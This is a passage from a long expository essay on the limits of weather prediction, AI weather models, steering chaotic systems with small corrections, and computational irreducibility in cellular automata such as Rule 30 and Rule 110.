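The result depends on p. If p is 3, every halving adds the same five days and there is no finite limit. Aircraft measurements suggest that p is close to 3 for large weather systems and close to 5/3 for eddies smaller than a few hundred kilometres. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it used equations for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for a 5/3 spectrum at the scale of large weather systems. *Long range predictability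 of atmospheric flows*, a 2001 paper that also used two-dimensional equations, found that interactions among many eddies can make the large ones more predictable. The theory still gives a finite horizon if the smaller eddies follow the 5/3 law, but it does not determine how many days that is, as Lorenz (1975) also noted.

The series also ends, because viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than a few millimetres. Below that size the ordinary horizon formula applies again, but errors grow so quickly there that measuring a thousand times as precisely would extend the forecast by only seconds.

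### Estimates of the limit

Researchers estimate the limit by running weather models from nearly perfect starting conditions. In *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (2019), Zhang, Emanuel and colleagues used two of the most detailed global models of the time. They ran ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, with ECMWF's model on a 9 km grid. They also ran identical twins with an American model on a 3 km grid. Identical twins are two runs of the same model from almost the same start, one of which stands in for the real weather. Both runs have the same model flaws, so they diverge only because of the difference at the start.

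The limit was estimated at about two weeks. Penn State, where Zhang worked, said that reliable forecasts then reached nine or ten days and that new technology could add another four or five over the coming decades. Two other researchers questioned the methods. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) put the maximum gain at five days, which would require a nearly perfect model and starting errors cut to about 10% of their current size. If cutting starting errors tenfold adds five days, errors double about every day and a half. Under the ordinary horizon formula, the next tenfold cut would add another five days, but under Lorenz's theory it would add much less.

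*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reviews several other estimates, which the table includes along with Lorenz's.

| Method | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Early global model (1966), with errors doubling every five days | about two weeks |
| Lorenz's turbulence model (1969) | slightly over two weeks |
| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | about 15 days in midlatitudes |
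| Identical twins in models detailed enough to form storm clouds | 17 days in midlatitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Averages over an ensemble of forecasts | about 23 days |

The last figure is higher because averaging removes unpredictable details. The estimates agree fairly well, but none is a direct measurement of the atmosphere. A twin experiment shows how fast errors grow in a model, and the real atmosphere may behave differently.

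Starting errors in the large weather systems currently limit forecasts more than small-scale errors do. In high-resolution simulations, tiny errors grow first in thunderstorms, where the clouds in two runs that start almost identically lose all resemblance within six to 12 hours. The errors then spread outwards and reach the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. Tobias Selz and colleagues estimated in 2022 that this process becomes the main problem only once starting errors fall to about 10% of today's (cited in Selz and Craig, 2026, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*). Durran and Gingrich (2014) reached a similar conclusion from simulations of two winter storms. Forecasters can therefore still improve forecasts a good deal by measuring the large patterns better.

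### What AI has changed

Most AI weather models are neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather. The data usually come from a reanalysis, which reconstructs that weather by combining old observations with a physics-based model. The network predicts the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its state at one moment, and repeating this step produces a longer forecast. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) note in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that such models have beaten the best physics-based forecasts up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

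The clearest recent gain is in forecasting hurricanes and other tropical cyclones. In August 2026 Google DeepMind published a model in Nature whose three-day forecasts of a storm's path, its strength and the extent of its winds are, on average, as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The company equates the improvement to about a decade of normal progress (*AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones*, 2026).

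The model has also done well in live use. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. DeepMind's errors in predicting a storm's path five days ahead were up to 30% smaller. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength, and a method that combines several models did better than either. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October DeepMind's model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana.

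The comparison with the Hurricane Center is not a pure test of skill. Its forecasters accept some loss of accuracy to avoid sudden changes from one forecast to the next, because it is hard to plan an evacuation around a predicted path that keeps jumping. They also use DeepMind's model.

Not all AI models predict hurricanes well. ECMWF's AI model badly underestimated the strength of storms, with an error of around 70 knots in a set of difficult cases. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that a simple correction reduced the error to about 23 knots.

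These gains probably come mostly from better models and better use of past data. Better measurements do not explain them, because AI models generally start from the same estimates of the current weather as physics-based models. DeepMind trained its model on global weather and expert records of nearly 5,000 storms together, so the model could learn how storms usually develop from what is visible on a coarse map. Its data have a resolution of only 28 km, too coarse to show much of a hurricane's core. DeepMind says the reason for the model's accuracy at this resolution is still an open question.

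*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that coarse data help because a network can learn the average effect of small eddies on large ones without reproducing the fast error growth that comes with small eddies. The paper tests this on a toy atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them well. Networks given the full data behaved more like the true system, but their forecasts of the slow variables had errors about seven times as large.

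They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei made up of four separate networks. The network that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one that moves forward an hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the hourly network has to run 24 times as often and its own errors accumulate.

Faster models help forecasters estimate the odds of rare events, though they do not extend how far ahead forecasters can predict. DeepMind's model produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on a specialised chip, so in 2026 it generated 1,000 scenarios for each storm, up from 50 the year before. If a storm has a 1% chance of strengthening suddenly, there is a 60% chance that none of 50 scenarios will show it, but about ten of 1,000 will.

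None of this conflicts with a limit of about two weeks. Gaining a day at a range of three days brings hurricane forecasts closer to the limit set by chaos, and there is still room for improvement. But the success of AI does refute an older estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed a method that searches the records for a day almost identical to today and predicts that the weather will develop as it did then. Neural networks needed only about 40 years of data because they can learn patterns that also apply to weather that isn't in the records. The estimate was correct at most for the search method, much as Haken's theorem applies only to the proof method called resolution.

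### Has AI shown that the limit is wrong?

Vonich and Hakim claim that skilful forecasts more than 30 days ahead are possible in principle. They used GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, to look for better starting conditions. They ran a two-day forecast from the reanalysis, compared it with what happened, and calculated how each number in the starting state affected the error. They then adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, repeated this many times, and lengthened the forecast by three days at a time.

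Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the weather, yet they cut the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of these starting times, they extended the fitting to 32 days. Those forecasts were useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, and remained measurably better than unadjusted ones up to day 33.

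Nobody can make a real forecast this way, because the method requires knowing the outcome in advance. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and present the result as proof that such starting conditions exist. They argue that the most natural explanation is that the atmosphere's large patterns are predictable that far ahead and that small-scale errors affect them only weakly.

Another possible explanation is that a starting state can be adjusted afterwards to make up for disturbances that nobody could have predicted. Take a number between 0 and 1. At each step, double it, drop any whole part, and add a tiny random kick. Nobody can forecast the result for long, because the effect of every kick keeps doubling. But someone who later knows all the kicks can add half of the first kick to the starting number, a quarter of the second, an eighth of the third, and so on. From this adjusted start, the rule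 without kicks stays within the size of the largest kick of the actual sequence forever. Mathematicians call this shadowing. If small eddies act like the kicks, there could be a starting state that makes GraphCast follow the real weather for a month, even though nobody could have predicted the weather that far ahead.

Several of Vonich and Hakim's own results fit this explanation. When they fitted the first 14 days, errors after day 14 grew as they do in ordinary forecasts. The advantage disappeared near day 30, about 16 days after the last fitted data, and that interval is close to the conventional limit. In the forecasts fitted to 32 days, the advantage disappeared by about day 37. The longer fits also required adjustments too fine for the usual seven-digit arithmetic, and no instrument measures the weather to seven digits.

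At four days, the adjusted starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, and they made some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse. Much of the adjustment therefore probably compensated for GraphCast's own flaws. Pangu-Weather's improvement suggests that the adjustments also corrected some real errors in the reanalysis. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and separate evidence suggests that this circulation is too weak in the reanalysis. But adding only the average adjustment reduced forecast errors by just 1–2%.

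GraphCast may also be the wrong kind of model for testing Lorenz's limit. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, gave Pangu-Weather very small starting errors and found that it failed to reproduce the fast early growth of such errors. With starting errors as large as today's, it behaved much like physics-based models. In a 2026 study, they tested six AI models, including GraphCast, with starting errors reduced to 0.1% of the usual size, and compared them with a physics-based model on a 2.5 km grid. Some of the AI models showed no fast growth, and others showed it only because of numerical noise, which in some cases changed with the type of processor. Chen and colleagues found that four AI models designed to produce ensembles also struggle to reproduce fast early growth.

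Hassanzadeh and colleagues found another sign that AI models learn a smoother system than the real atmosphere. They trained networks to run the weather backwards, and one could reconstruct past weather with some skill as far back as 6.5 days. This should be practically impossible, because running the equations backwards reverses friction and mixing, which makes small errors grow extremely fast.

Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real weather and not just another run of the same model, so the missing error growth may not be a flaw. Putting the adjusted starting states into a physics-based model detailed enough to form thunderstorms could settle much of the disagreement. If the forecasts stayed skilful well beyond two weeks, small-scale errors would probably matter less than Lorenz thought. Finding improved starting states using only observations made before the forecast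 begins would be an even better test. Better measurements will eventually test Lorenz's finite limit directly, because shrinking gains from each tenfold reduction in starting errors would confirm it, while a steady gain of about five days would show no sign of it.

For now, the conventional limit seems more likely to be roughly correct. Even if it is wrong, forecasts would not get much longer soon. The difference between two GraphCast runs with nearly identical starting conditions doubles about once a day. At that rate, extending forecasts from ten days to 30 would require starting errors about a million times smaller.

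### Forecasting months ahead

Some features of the weather can be predicted months ahead because they depend on things that change slowly, especially the ocean. The best-known example is El Niño, a warming of the eastern tropical Pacific that returns every two to seven years. Normally, winds push warm surface water towards Asia. When these winds weaken, warm water flows back east, which weakens them further. Warm water often builds up below the surface months beforehand, and the slow waves that carry it east take two or three months to cross the ocean. Buoys can measure this warm water, so forecasters can often predict an El Niño six months ahead. In 2019 Yoo-Geun Ham and colleagues reported that a neural network could predict El Niño with some skill up to 17 months ahead.

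El Niño in turn shifts the average weather in many parts of the world. Suppose it makes a region's winter 1°C warmer on average, while the temperature on any given day typically differs from normal by 5°C because of passing weather. The chance that a particular day is warmer than normal rises only from 50% to about 58%. But over a 90-day season, the daily ups and downs partly cancel out. If each spell of weather lasts about five days, the season contains 18 roughly independent spells, and the typical deviation of the average falls to 5/√18, or about 1.2°C. The chance of a warmer than normal winter is then about 80%, so a forecaster can make a useful prediction about the season's average temperature without being able to predict individual days.

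Bursts of wind over the Pacific limit El Niño forecasts, because nobody can predict them months ahead and they can strengthen an El Niño or stop it from developing. Forecasts made before the northern spring are less reliable, because disturbances grow most easily then. Outside the tropics, El Niño's effect on the weather is often small compared with the random variation between seasons, so even a perfect forecast of the ocean would leave much of the weather in a European winter unpredictable.

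## Can a system be steered or planned for when it cannot be predicted?

People can often steer a system whose distant future they cannot predict, as long as they can measure it frequently, push it in the right places and forecast what it will do next. A cyclist cannot say where the handlebars will point in a minute, but stays upright by correcting each wobble as it starts. Critics of the argument from chaos similarly argue that power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants, and that a long forecast is only one way to do that. Steering without a long forecast has worked well for small systems and for spacecraft, but so far only in simulations for the weather.

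In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for controlling chaos with small pushes. Around 1950, the mathematician John von Neumann had expected people to predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. In lectures in 1985, the physicist Freeman Dyson called this a mistake, because a small push to a chaotic system seems to lead only to a different chaotic motion. According to Dubé and Després (2000), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, Dyson's view was the usual one until the 1990 method was published.

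### The Ott–Grebogi–Yorke method

A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many periodic orbits, which are cycles it would repeat forever if it started exactly on one. These orbits are unstable, so the slightest deviation grows and the system wanders off. But it also passes close to each of them again sooner or later. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a periodic orbit and locate it, either from equations or from measurements.
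2. Work out how fast deviations grow near the orbit, and how a small change to some adjustable setting affects the system there.
3. Leave the system alone until it happens to come close to the orbit.
4. Change the setting just enough to bring the next step onto the orbit, or onto a path that leads to it.
5. Measure again and repeat.

The logistic map shows how small the corrections can be. The earlier example multiplied x(1 − x) by 4 at each step. If we multiply by r = 3.8 instead, the map is still chaotic. Its simplest periodic orbit is a single value, 2.8/3.8 or about 0.7368, which the map leaves unchanged. Near this value, each step multiplies a deviation by −1.8, and a small increase in r raises the next value by about 0.194 times that increase. To cancel a deviation, we therefore have to change r by 1.8/0.194, or about 9.28, times the deviation. The table starts at x = 0.74.

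| Step | Value with r fixed at 3.8 | Value with corrections | Corrected r for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7400 | 0.7400 | 3.8293 |
| 1 | 0.7311 | 0.7368 | 3.7992 |
| 2 | 0.7470 | 0.7368 | 3.8000 |
| 3 | 0.7181 | 0.7368 | 3.8000 |
| 8 | 0.9475 | 0.7368 | 3.8000 |
| 9 | 0.1891 | 0.7368 | 3.8000 |

The first correction changes r by 0.8% and the second by 0.02%. If each measurement is off by 0.0005, the controlled value stays within about 0.0009 of the target indefinitely, because each new measurement replaces the old error before it can grow. A forecaster with the same measurement error would lose track of the uncontrolled map after about a dozen steps.

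Smaller corrections require a longer wait. If r may change by at most 1%, the method can act only when the value is within about 0.004 of the target, which happens roughly once in 100 steps. With a limit of 0.1%, the wait is about ten times as long. Dubé and Després waited until the value was within 0.0001. They then held the map in cycles of one, two, four, five and seven steps in turn, for 2,000 steps each.

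Small corrections are enough to steer the system because it is chaotic. A chaotic system has many different orbits, and a controller can select one without forcing the system into a new one. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) points out that if a system has already settled into a stable orbit, a small change to a setting only shifts that orbit slightly.

William Ditto and colleagues tested the method in 1990 on a thin upright strip of magnetic metal that bends under its own weight. A magnetic field changes the strip's stiffness, so an oscillating field could make it sway chaotically. They adjusted the field slightly to make the strip repeat its motion every cycle or every second cycle, and could switch between the two at will. They had no equations for the strip and worked out the adjustments from measurements of its motion. Dubé and Després warn that in other systems noise can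 break the control, the wait can be very long, and settings can drift.

### Low-fuel routes through space

Space agencies have used the three-body problem, Amodei's example of a limit on prediction, to save fuel. A spacecraft can keep pace with the Earth at a point called L1, about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth towards the Sun. Orbits around L1 are unstable, so a craft there needs regular corrections, but a small push can also send it to many different places.

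NASA launched the ISEE-3 spacecraft to L1 in 1978 to study the solar wind, the stream of particles from the Sun. In June 1982 NASA moved it out of its orbit there and used five passes by the Moon to redirect it to a comet, which it reached in September 1985. *Alternative gravity-assist sequences for the ISEE-3 escape trajectory* (Muhonen, Davis and Dunham, 1984) describes several other sequences that would also have worked. The journey needed little fuel, but it still took 37 engine manoeuvres, according to HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner*. The Christian Science Monitor's *NASA craft to rendezvous with a comet* reports that officials considered the trip only after realising how much fuel was left.

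In 1991, a similar route rescued Hiten, a Japanese probe that had too little fuel to enter orbit around the Moon in the usual way (*Multi-Fidelity Modelling of Low-Energy Trajectories for Space Mission Design*, 2020). The drawback is that such routes can take a long time to fly (*Using Chaos to Guide a Spacecraft to the moon*, 2000).

Genesis, a NASA mission to bring back samples of the solar wind, depended even more on these unstable orbits. Serban, Koon and colleagues (2000), in *Halo Orbit Mission Correction Maneuvers Using Optimal Control*, report that the three-year route needed only one planned manoeuvre of less than 6 metres per second. The boost out of Earth orbit was about 3,200 metres per second.

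That figure assumes a flight without errors. The launch rocket's speed would typically be wrong by about 7 metres per second, and correcting the error takes a larger change in speed as the craft climbs away from the Earth and slows down. The planners therefore had a reserve of 150 metres per second for the outward journey, 25 times the planned manoeuvre.

In *Genesis Halo Orbit Station Keeping Design*, Williams, Barden and colleagues (2000) simulated how often Genesis would have to correct its course while circling L1, with the correction dates fixed in advance. Each circuit takes about six months.

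| Corrections per circuit | Largest correction allowed | Simulated flights lost, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 metres per second | 825 |
| 2 | 20 metres per second | more than 500 |
| 3 | 2.5 metres per second | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 metres per second | 0 |

Adding one correction per circuit helped far more than making each one eight times as strong. With three per circuit, the corrections totalled only 1.75 metres per second on average over 680 days. But each correction had to push the craft roughly towards the Sun, and the engineers wanted each to be at least 1 metre per second. Meeting both conditions raised the average total to about 18 metres per second, so the hardware limits accounted for more of the fuel use than the instability did.

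The route worked, and the capsule reached Utah in 2004. Engineers had installed the parachute's trigger sensors backwards, so the parachute did not open and the capsule crashed.

### Nudging simulated weather

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, asked whether small nudges could also steer the weather. They started with Lorenz's 1963 model, whose trajectory is shaped like a butterfly, with one wing for each direction of circulation. They aimed to keep the trajectory in one wing.

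One run of the model stands in for nature, and the controller sees it only through noisy measurements. Every eight time steps, the controller uses new measurements to update three simulations and runs them ahead by about four circuits. If any of them switches wings, the controller nudges nature at each step until the next measurement. It bases the nudges on the difference between a simulation that switches and one that does not.

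With nudges only about 3.5% as large as a typical measurement error, nature stayed in the chosen wing in 39 of 40 experiments, each lasting about 107 circuits. Nudges ten times as large succeeded in only 21 of the 40 experiments, and nudges much smaller than 3.5% nearly always failed. Forecasts of less than about 2.5 circuits also rarely worked. Steering therefore still required prediction, but a constantly renewed forecast of four circuits was enough to maintain control for more than 100.

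In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (2023), Sun, Miyoshi and Richard used small nudges to avoid extreme events in a larger toy model. *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections* (2026) reports a similar result in a simulated turbulent flow, using very little energy.

*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), by Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, may describe the most realistic test so far of a controller that cannot see the true state. They simulated an idealised cyclone on a 5 km grid with a detailed weather model. Each hour, the controller used 100 simulations and a one-hour forecast to decide where to remove water vapour near the sea surface. The best places were about 250 km from the centre, where drier air weakened the storm's tall clouds. University of Osaka's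 *Exploring the feasibility of typhoon control* (2026) reports that removing less than 1% of the vapour in the lowest layer weakened the storm, raising its central pressure by about 3 hectopascals and cutting its strongest winds by about 5 metres per second.

Nobody could do this to a real storm today. The controller received measurements of wind, temperature and humidity every 10 km, every hour. Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, but it had to remove about half a gram of vapour from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that is nearly 300,000 tonnes of water an hour, in a location that keeps changing. Sawada and colleagues simulated only one storm, so the success rate is unknown. Their method failed in the version that intervened least.

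Nakano, Nasuno and Kodama's *Control simulation experiments using a differentiable global climate model* (2026) adjusted air temperatures in a partly AI-based climate model until its forecast for the 2018 typhoon Jebi moved towards a chosen pressure pattern. This resembles Vonich and Hakim's hindsight fitting. It shows that the model responds to such changes, which is weaker evidence than steering a storm using imperfect measurements would be. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) looks for ways to change rainfall in AI weather models. Some AI models fail to reproduce the fast growth of small errors, so a nudge that works in them may not work in the real atmosphere.

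Attempts to steer real weather have a poor record. From 1962 to 1983 the American project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them from aircraft. Researchers eventually found that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for the method to work, and that untreated storms often go through the same changes that had been taken as evidence of success. Japan now has a research programme that aims to reduce heavy rainfall by 2050.

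### Planning without a single forecast

A planner who cannot steer the weather can still prepare for it. Forecasters run an ensemble of simulations and count how often each outcome occurs to estimate its probability. Suppose a city can spend $1 million on flood protection that would prevent $20 million of damage. If 10 of 100 simulations show a flood, the expected loss without protection is $2 million, so the protection is worth buying. The same is true whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 5%, so the city can decide without knowing whether a flood will come.

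This works only if the odds are about right. If the simulations start too close together, they will agree too much and make the forecast look too certain. NOAA's *Study showing how small errors in observations and models can impact predictability* stresses that the differences between starting conditions have to be the right size. Far beyond the prediction horizon, an ensemble gives little more than the usual odds for the season, which may still be enough to decide how high to build a sea wall.

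Planners can also set the size of a reserve from the odds of high demand, without forecasting demand on any particular day. Suppose a hospital uses an average of 100 units of blood a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and demand follows a bell curve. A stock of 147 units is then enough on 99% of days. If ten such hospitals have independent demand and share their stock, they need about 1,147 units in total instead of 1,470, because high demand at one usually coincides with ordinary demand at another. An epidemic would raise demand at all ten together, making the shared stock too small.

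People can also make their surroundings more regular. A greenhouse protects a crop from frost without anyone forecasting or controlling the weather outside, and a reservoir evens out a river's flow. Turning down the heating in Lorenz's 1963 model removes the chaos. This takes a much larger change than the Ott–Grebogi–Yorke method does, but afterwards nobody has to keep measuring and correcting the system.

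### What steering requires

Feedback fails if the corrections come too slowly. Errors in the double pendulum from the earlier table grow about 8% in a hundredth of a second, but more than 2,000-fold in a second. In the early 2000s, control theorists proved that if errors grow by a factor g at each step, a controller must receive at least log₂ g bits of information per step to hold the system near an unstable state. That is 0.85 bits a step for the logistic map above and about 11 bits a second for the double pendulum. In a system with many unstable directions, these requirements add up, and greater intelligence cannot reduce them.

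That much information is easy to collect from a pendulum but may be hard to collect from an economy or an atmosphere. The controller must also be able to act again for feedback to help. In the AI Impacts story, the boxed AI makes one remark and can neither observe nor correct what follows. An AI that talks to the same people every day could adjust what it says to how they respond, and would need to predict only their next few reactions.

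Chaos can magnify a small push into a large difference, but in *A duality principle for chaotic systems*, Miyoshi observes that this takes longer than anyone can forecast. By then, measurement errors have grown too. Miyoshi proposes to keep pushing the real system towards a simulated course with a good outcome, much as forecasters keep adjusting their models to match observations.

Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, examines what happens if the controller can act only in one region. Deviations then flow in from outside, where they grow unchecked. The time for which the controller can keep the region close to a chosen course is roughly

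T ≈ (1/λ) ln[(γ + λ)E_in / (bE_out)].

λ is the rate at which deviations grow outside the region, γ is the rate at which the controller shrinks them inside, and b measures how strongly the outside affects the inside. E_in and E_out are the initial differences between the actual and chosen states inside and outside the region. If γ is already much larger than λ, making it a thousand times larger adds only about 6.9 Lyapunov times, the same gain that prediction gets from measuring a thousand times as precisely.

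Sawada tested this on a simulated chaotic surface. Enough controllers spread over the whole surface kept it on the chosen course, but equally strong controllers confined to a small square did so only briefly. Sawada concludes that nobody can make the whole atmosphere follow an arbitrary course. A controller would have to keep choosing new targets that differ from the natural weather only within the region it can influence, such as a weaker version of an isolated thunderstorm. This allows some useful steering, but only towards outcomes close to what would have happened anyway.

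Miyoshi and Sun acknowledge that keeping the system on one wing of the butterfly may not suit everyone, and a system that responds to small nudges also responds to a rival's. In the logistic example, suppose a rival can also change r at each step, and the controller finds out only afterwards. Undoing the effect takes a change 1.8 times as large as the rival's, so to be sure of holding the target, the controller must be able to change r by at least 1.8 times as much as the rival can.

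Avoiding a bad outcome can take less force than holding an exact course. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) describes a method that keeps the Lorenz system out of one unwanted long-term state with corrections of at most 0.055, even though random disturbances can reach 0.080. The method keeps the system in states from which a small correction will still be enough after the next disturbance.

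## Are there processes that can only be run, not shortcut?

Some processes provably have no large shortcut. The proofs cover systems that can run any program, and nobody has extended them to a process in nature or to the simple example that made the idea famous. Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea of computational irreducibility in a 1985 physics paper and based much of his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* on it. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) summarises the claim that simulating most non-trivial systems takes roughly as many steps as the systems themselves take.

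Wolfram bases his case for computational irreducibility on a broader conjecture, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which states that almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. On this view, no brain, computer or other intelligence could predict the outcome of such a process before it finishes. But this inference looks weak, because equally sophisticated computations can differ greatly in speed. Two programs on the same computer can produce the same output even though one takes a million times as long.

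### Rule 30 and Rule 90

Wolfram's best-known example is Rule 30, a cellular automaton on a single row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour is 1 and both the cell itself and its right neighbour are 0, or if its left neighbour is 0 and at least one of the other two is 1. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. The table shows both rules starting from a single 1, without the endless zeros on either side.

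| Row | Rule 30 | Rule 90 |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 101 |
| 2 | 11001 | 10001 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1010101 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 100000001 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 10100000101 |

For instance, in Rule 30, the middle cell of row 1 and both its neighbours are 1, so the middle cell of row 2 is 0.

Rule 90 has a shortcut. After two steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the cells two places to its left and right was 1, because the contributions from the middle cancel. The same is true of four steps and four places, eight steps and eight places, and so on for every power of two. One million is the sum of seven powers of two: 524,288, 262,144, 131,072, 65,536, 16,384, 512 and 64. Starting from a single 1, we can reach row one million in seven jumps, each of which replaces every 1 with two 1s. That row has 128 ones, at the positions we get by adding or subtracting each of the seven numbers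 from the starting position. Running the rule one step at a time would take about a trillion cell updates.

Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 30. Its left side settles into stripes, but the middle column (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 in the table) looks like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram (2019) reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that the first billion cells of the column contain 50,076 more ones than zeros. A billion fair coin tosses would typically give a difference of about 32,000, so this excess is unremarkable.

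### The Rule 30 prizes

In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the middle column:

1. Does it ever start repeating?
2. Do ones and zeros occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does finding the nth cell take at least about n steps of computation?

All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an amateur project's web page.

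The first question has seen the most progress. Rule 30 can also run sideways, because a cell's new value, its old value and its right neighbour determine its left neighbour. Two adjacent columns therefore determine everything to their left. If both eventually repeated, the whole pattern to their left would too. Erica Jen used this in 1986 to show that at most one column can repeat. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, September 2026) proved that no column ever settles on a single value if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of ones. Holding the middle cell at 0 forever, for example, would require infinitely many ones to its left. The next case, a column that ends up repeating every two steps, is still open.

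On the second question, *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if every starting cell is an independent coin toss, each later cell is 1 with probability exactly one half. The proof does not cover the run from a single 1.

The third question tests irreducibility. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out one kind of simple formula for Rule 30's middle column. Such a formula would be a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the binary digits of n, starting with the last, and then outputs the nth cell. The machine would need at least 8,191 states, whereas two are enough to tell whether those digits include an odd number of ones. This makes a very simple pattern in the digits unlikely, but other sorts of formula remain possible.

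A yes to the third question would prove less than Wolfram's general claim. Direct simulation takes about n² cell updates to reach the nth cell. A method that took n steps would reach the millionth cell about a million times faster, and the answer could still be yes.

Wolfram compares the column with the digits of π. Until the 1990s, people assumed that finding the nth digit meant computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to calculate binary digits of π without the earlier ones, although it still takes at least about n steps. So we may be able to skip a process's intermediate results and still have to do the work. Wolfram also describes a four-colour automaton whose middle column looks random for about 250 steps and then keeps one colour for at least a million.

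### Rule 110 and the limits of parallel computing

Much more is known about Rule 110, which is just as simple. Under it, a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, and Wolfram's book described the result. The proof works by choosing a starting row in which small patterns travel sideways and collide, so that the collisions process data.

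The collisions simulate a cyclic tag system, which consists of a string of digits and a repeating list of words. At each step the system deletes the string's first digit, adds the current word to the end if that digit was 1, and moves on to the next word. With the words 00 and 1, the string 101 becomes 0100, then 100, then 0000. Tag systems can simulate any computer. Matthew Cook's *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) gives an explicit procedure for turning a program into a starting row.

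In Cook's original construction, simulating a program with n steps could take around 2ⁿ rows, so a formula that jumped straight to a distant row might only have undone this slowdown. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) describes an improved construction that needs only polynomially many rows. Given this construction, a method that found any cell of any Rule 110 run as quickly as the jumps do for Rule 90 could carry out every exponential-time computation in polynomial time. That would contradict the time hierarchy theorem, so no such method exists, whether or not P equals NP.

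The same reasoning covers some individual runs. Suppose a machine runs every possible program by alternating between them, a little at a time, as Levin's search does. A formula that jumped to any step of this single run would again speed up every program by more than is possible. So some runs provably have no shortcut like Rule 90's, but they come from machines built to run every program.

This proof leaves room for smaller savings. Simulating a program in Rule 110 is polynomially slower than running the program directly, so some method could still be polynomially faster than running Rule 110. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives a much tighter bound for an efficient universal machine, where no general method can speed up n steps by more than a factor of about (log n)². Both results concern methods that work for every starting row. Particular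 rows can still be predicted without simulation, such as a row of zeros, which never changes under Rule 110.

More processors might still help. NC is the class of problems that a parallel computer with polynomially many processors can solve in time polynomial in the logarithm of the input's length. For example, processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. Directly simulating a million steps of an automaton takes a million rounds, even if every cell has its own processor, because each row depends on the one before.

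Neary and Woods prove that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, which means the problem is in P and an NC algorithm for it would put every problem in P into NC. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* explains how such proofs work for two other automata. Any polynomial-time computation can be written as a circuit of logic gates, and the proof builds that circuit into the automaton's starting pattern, so predicting the automaton reveals the circuit's output. By contrast, a parallel computer can predict t steps of some "quasi-linear" automata in about log t or (log t)² rounds. For a million steps, that is roughly 20 or 400 rounds.

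If P differs from NC, no parallel computer of reasonable size can shorten every Rule 110 run this much. Most specialists believe that P differs from NC, but nobody has proved it. *OpenAI Math* (Fortnow, 2026), which catalogues the theoretical computer science in OpenAI's October release, lists no result on the question. The proofs that VP differs from VNP don't help either. Leslie Valiant and colleagues showed in 1983 that any small algebraic circuit of moderate degree has an equivalent that is still fairly small and needs very few rounds, so the algebraic analogue of P = NC is true.

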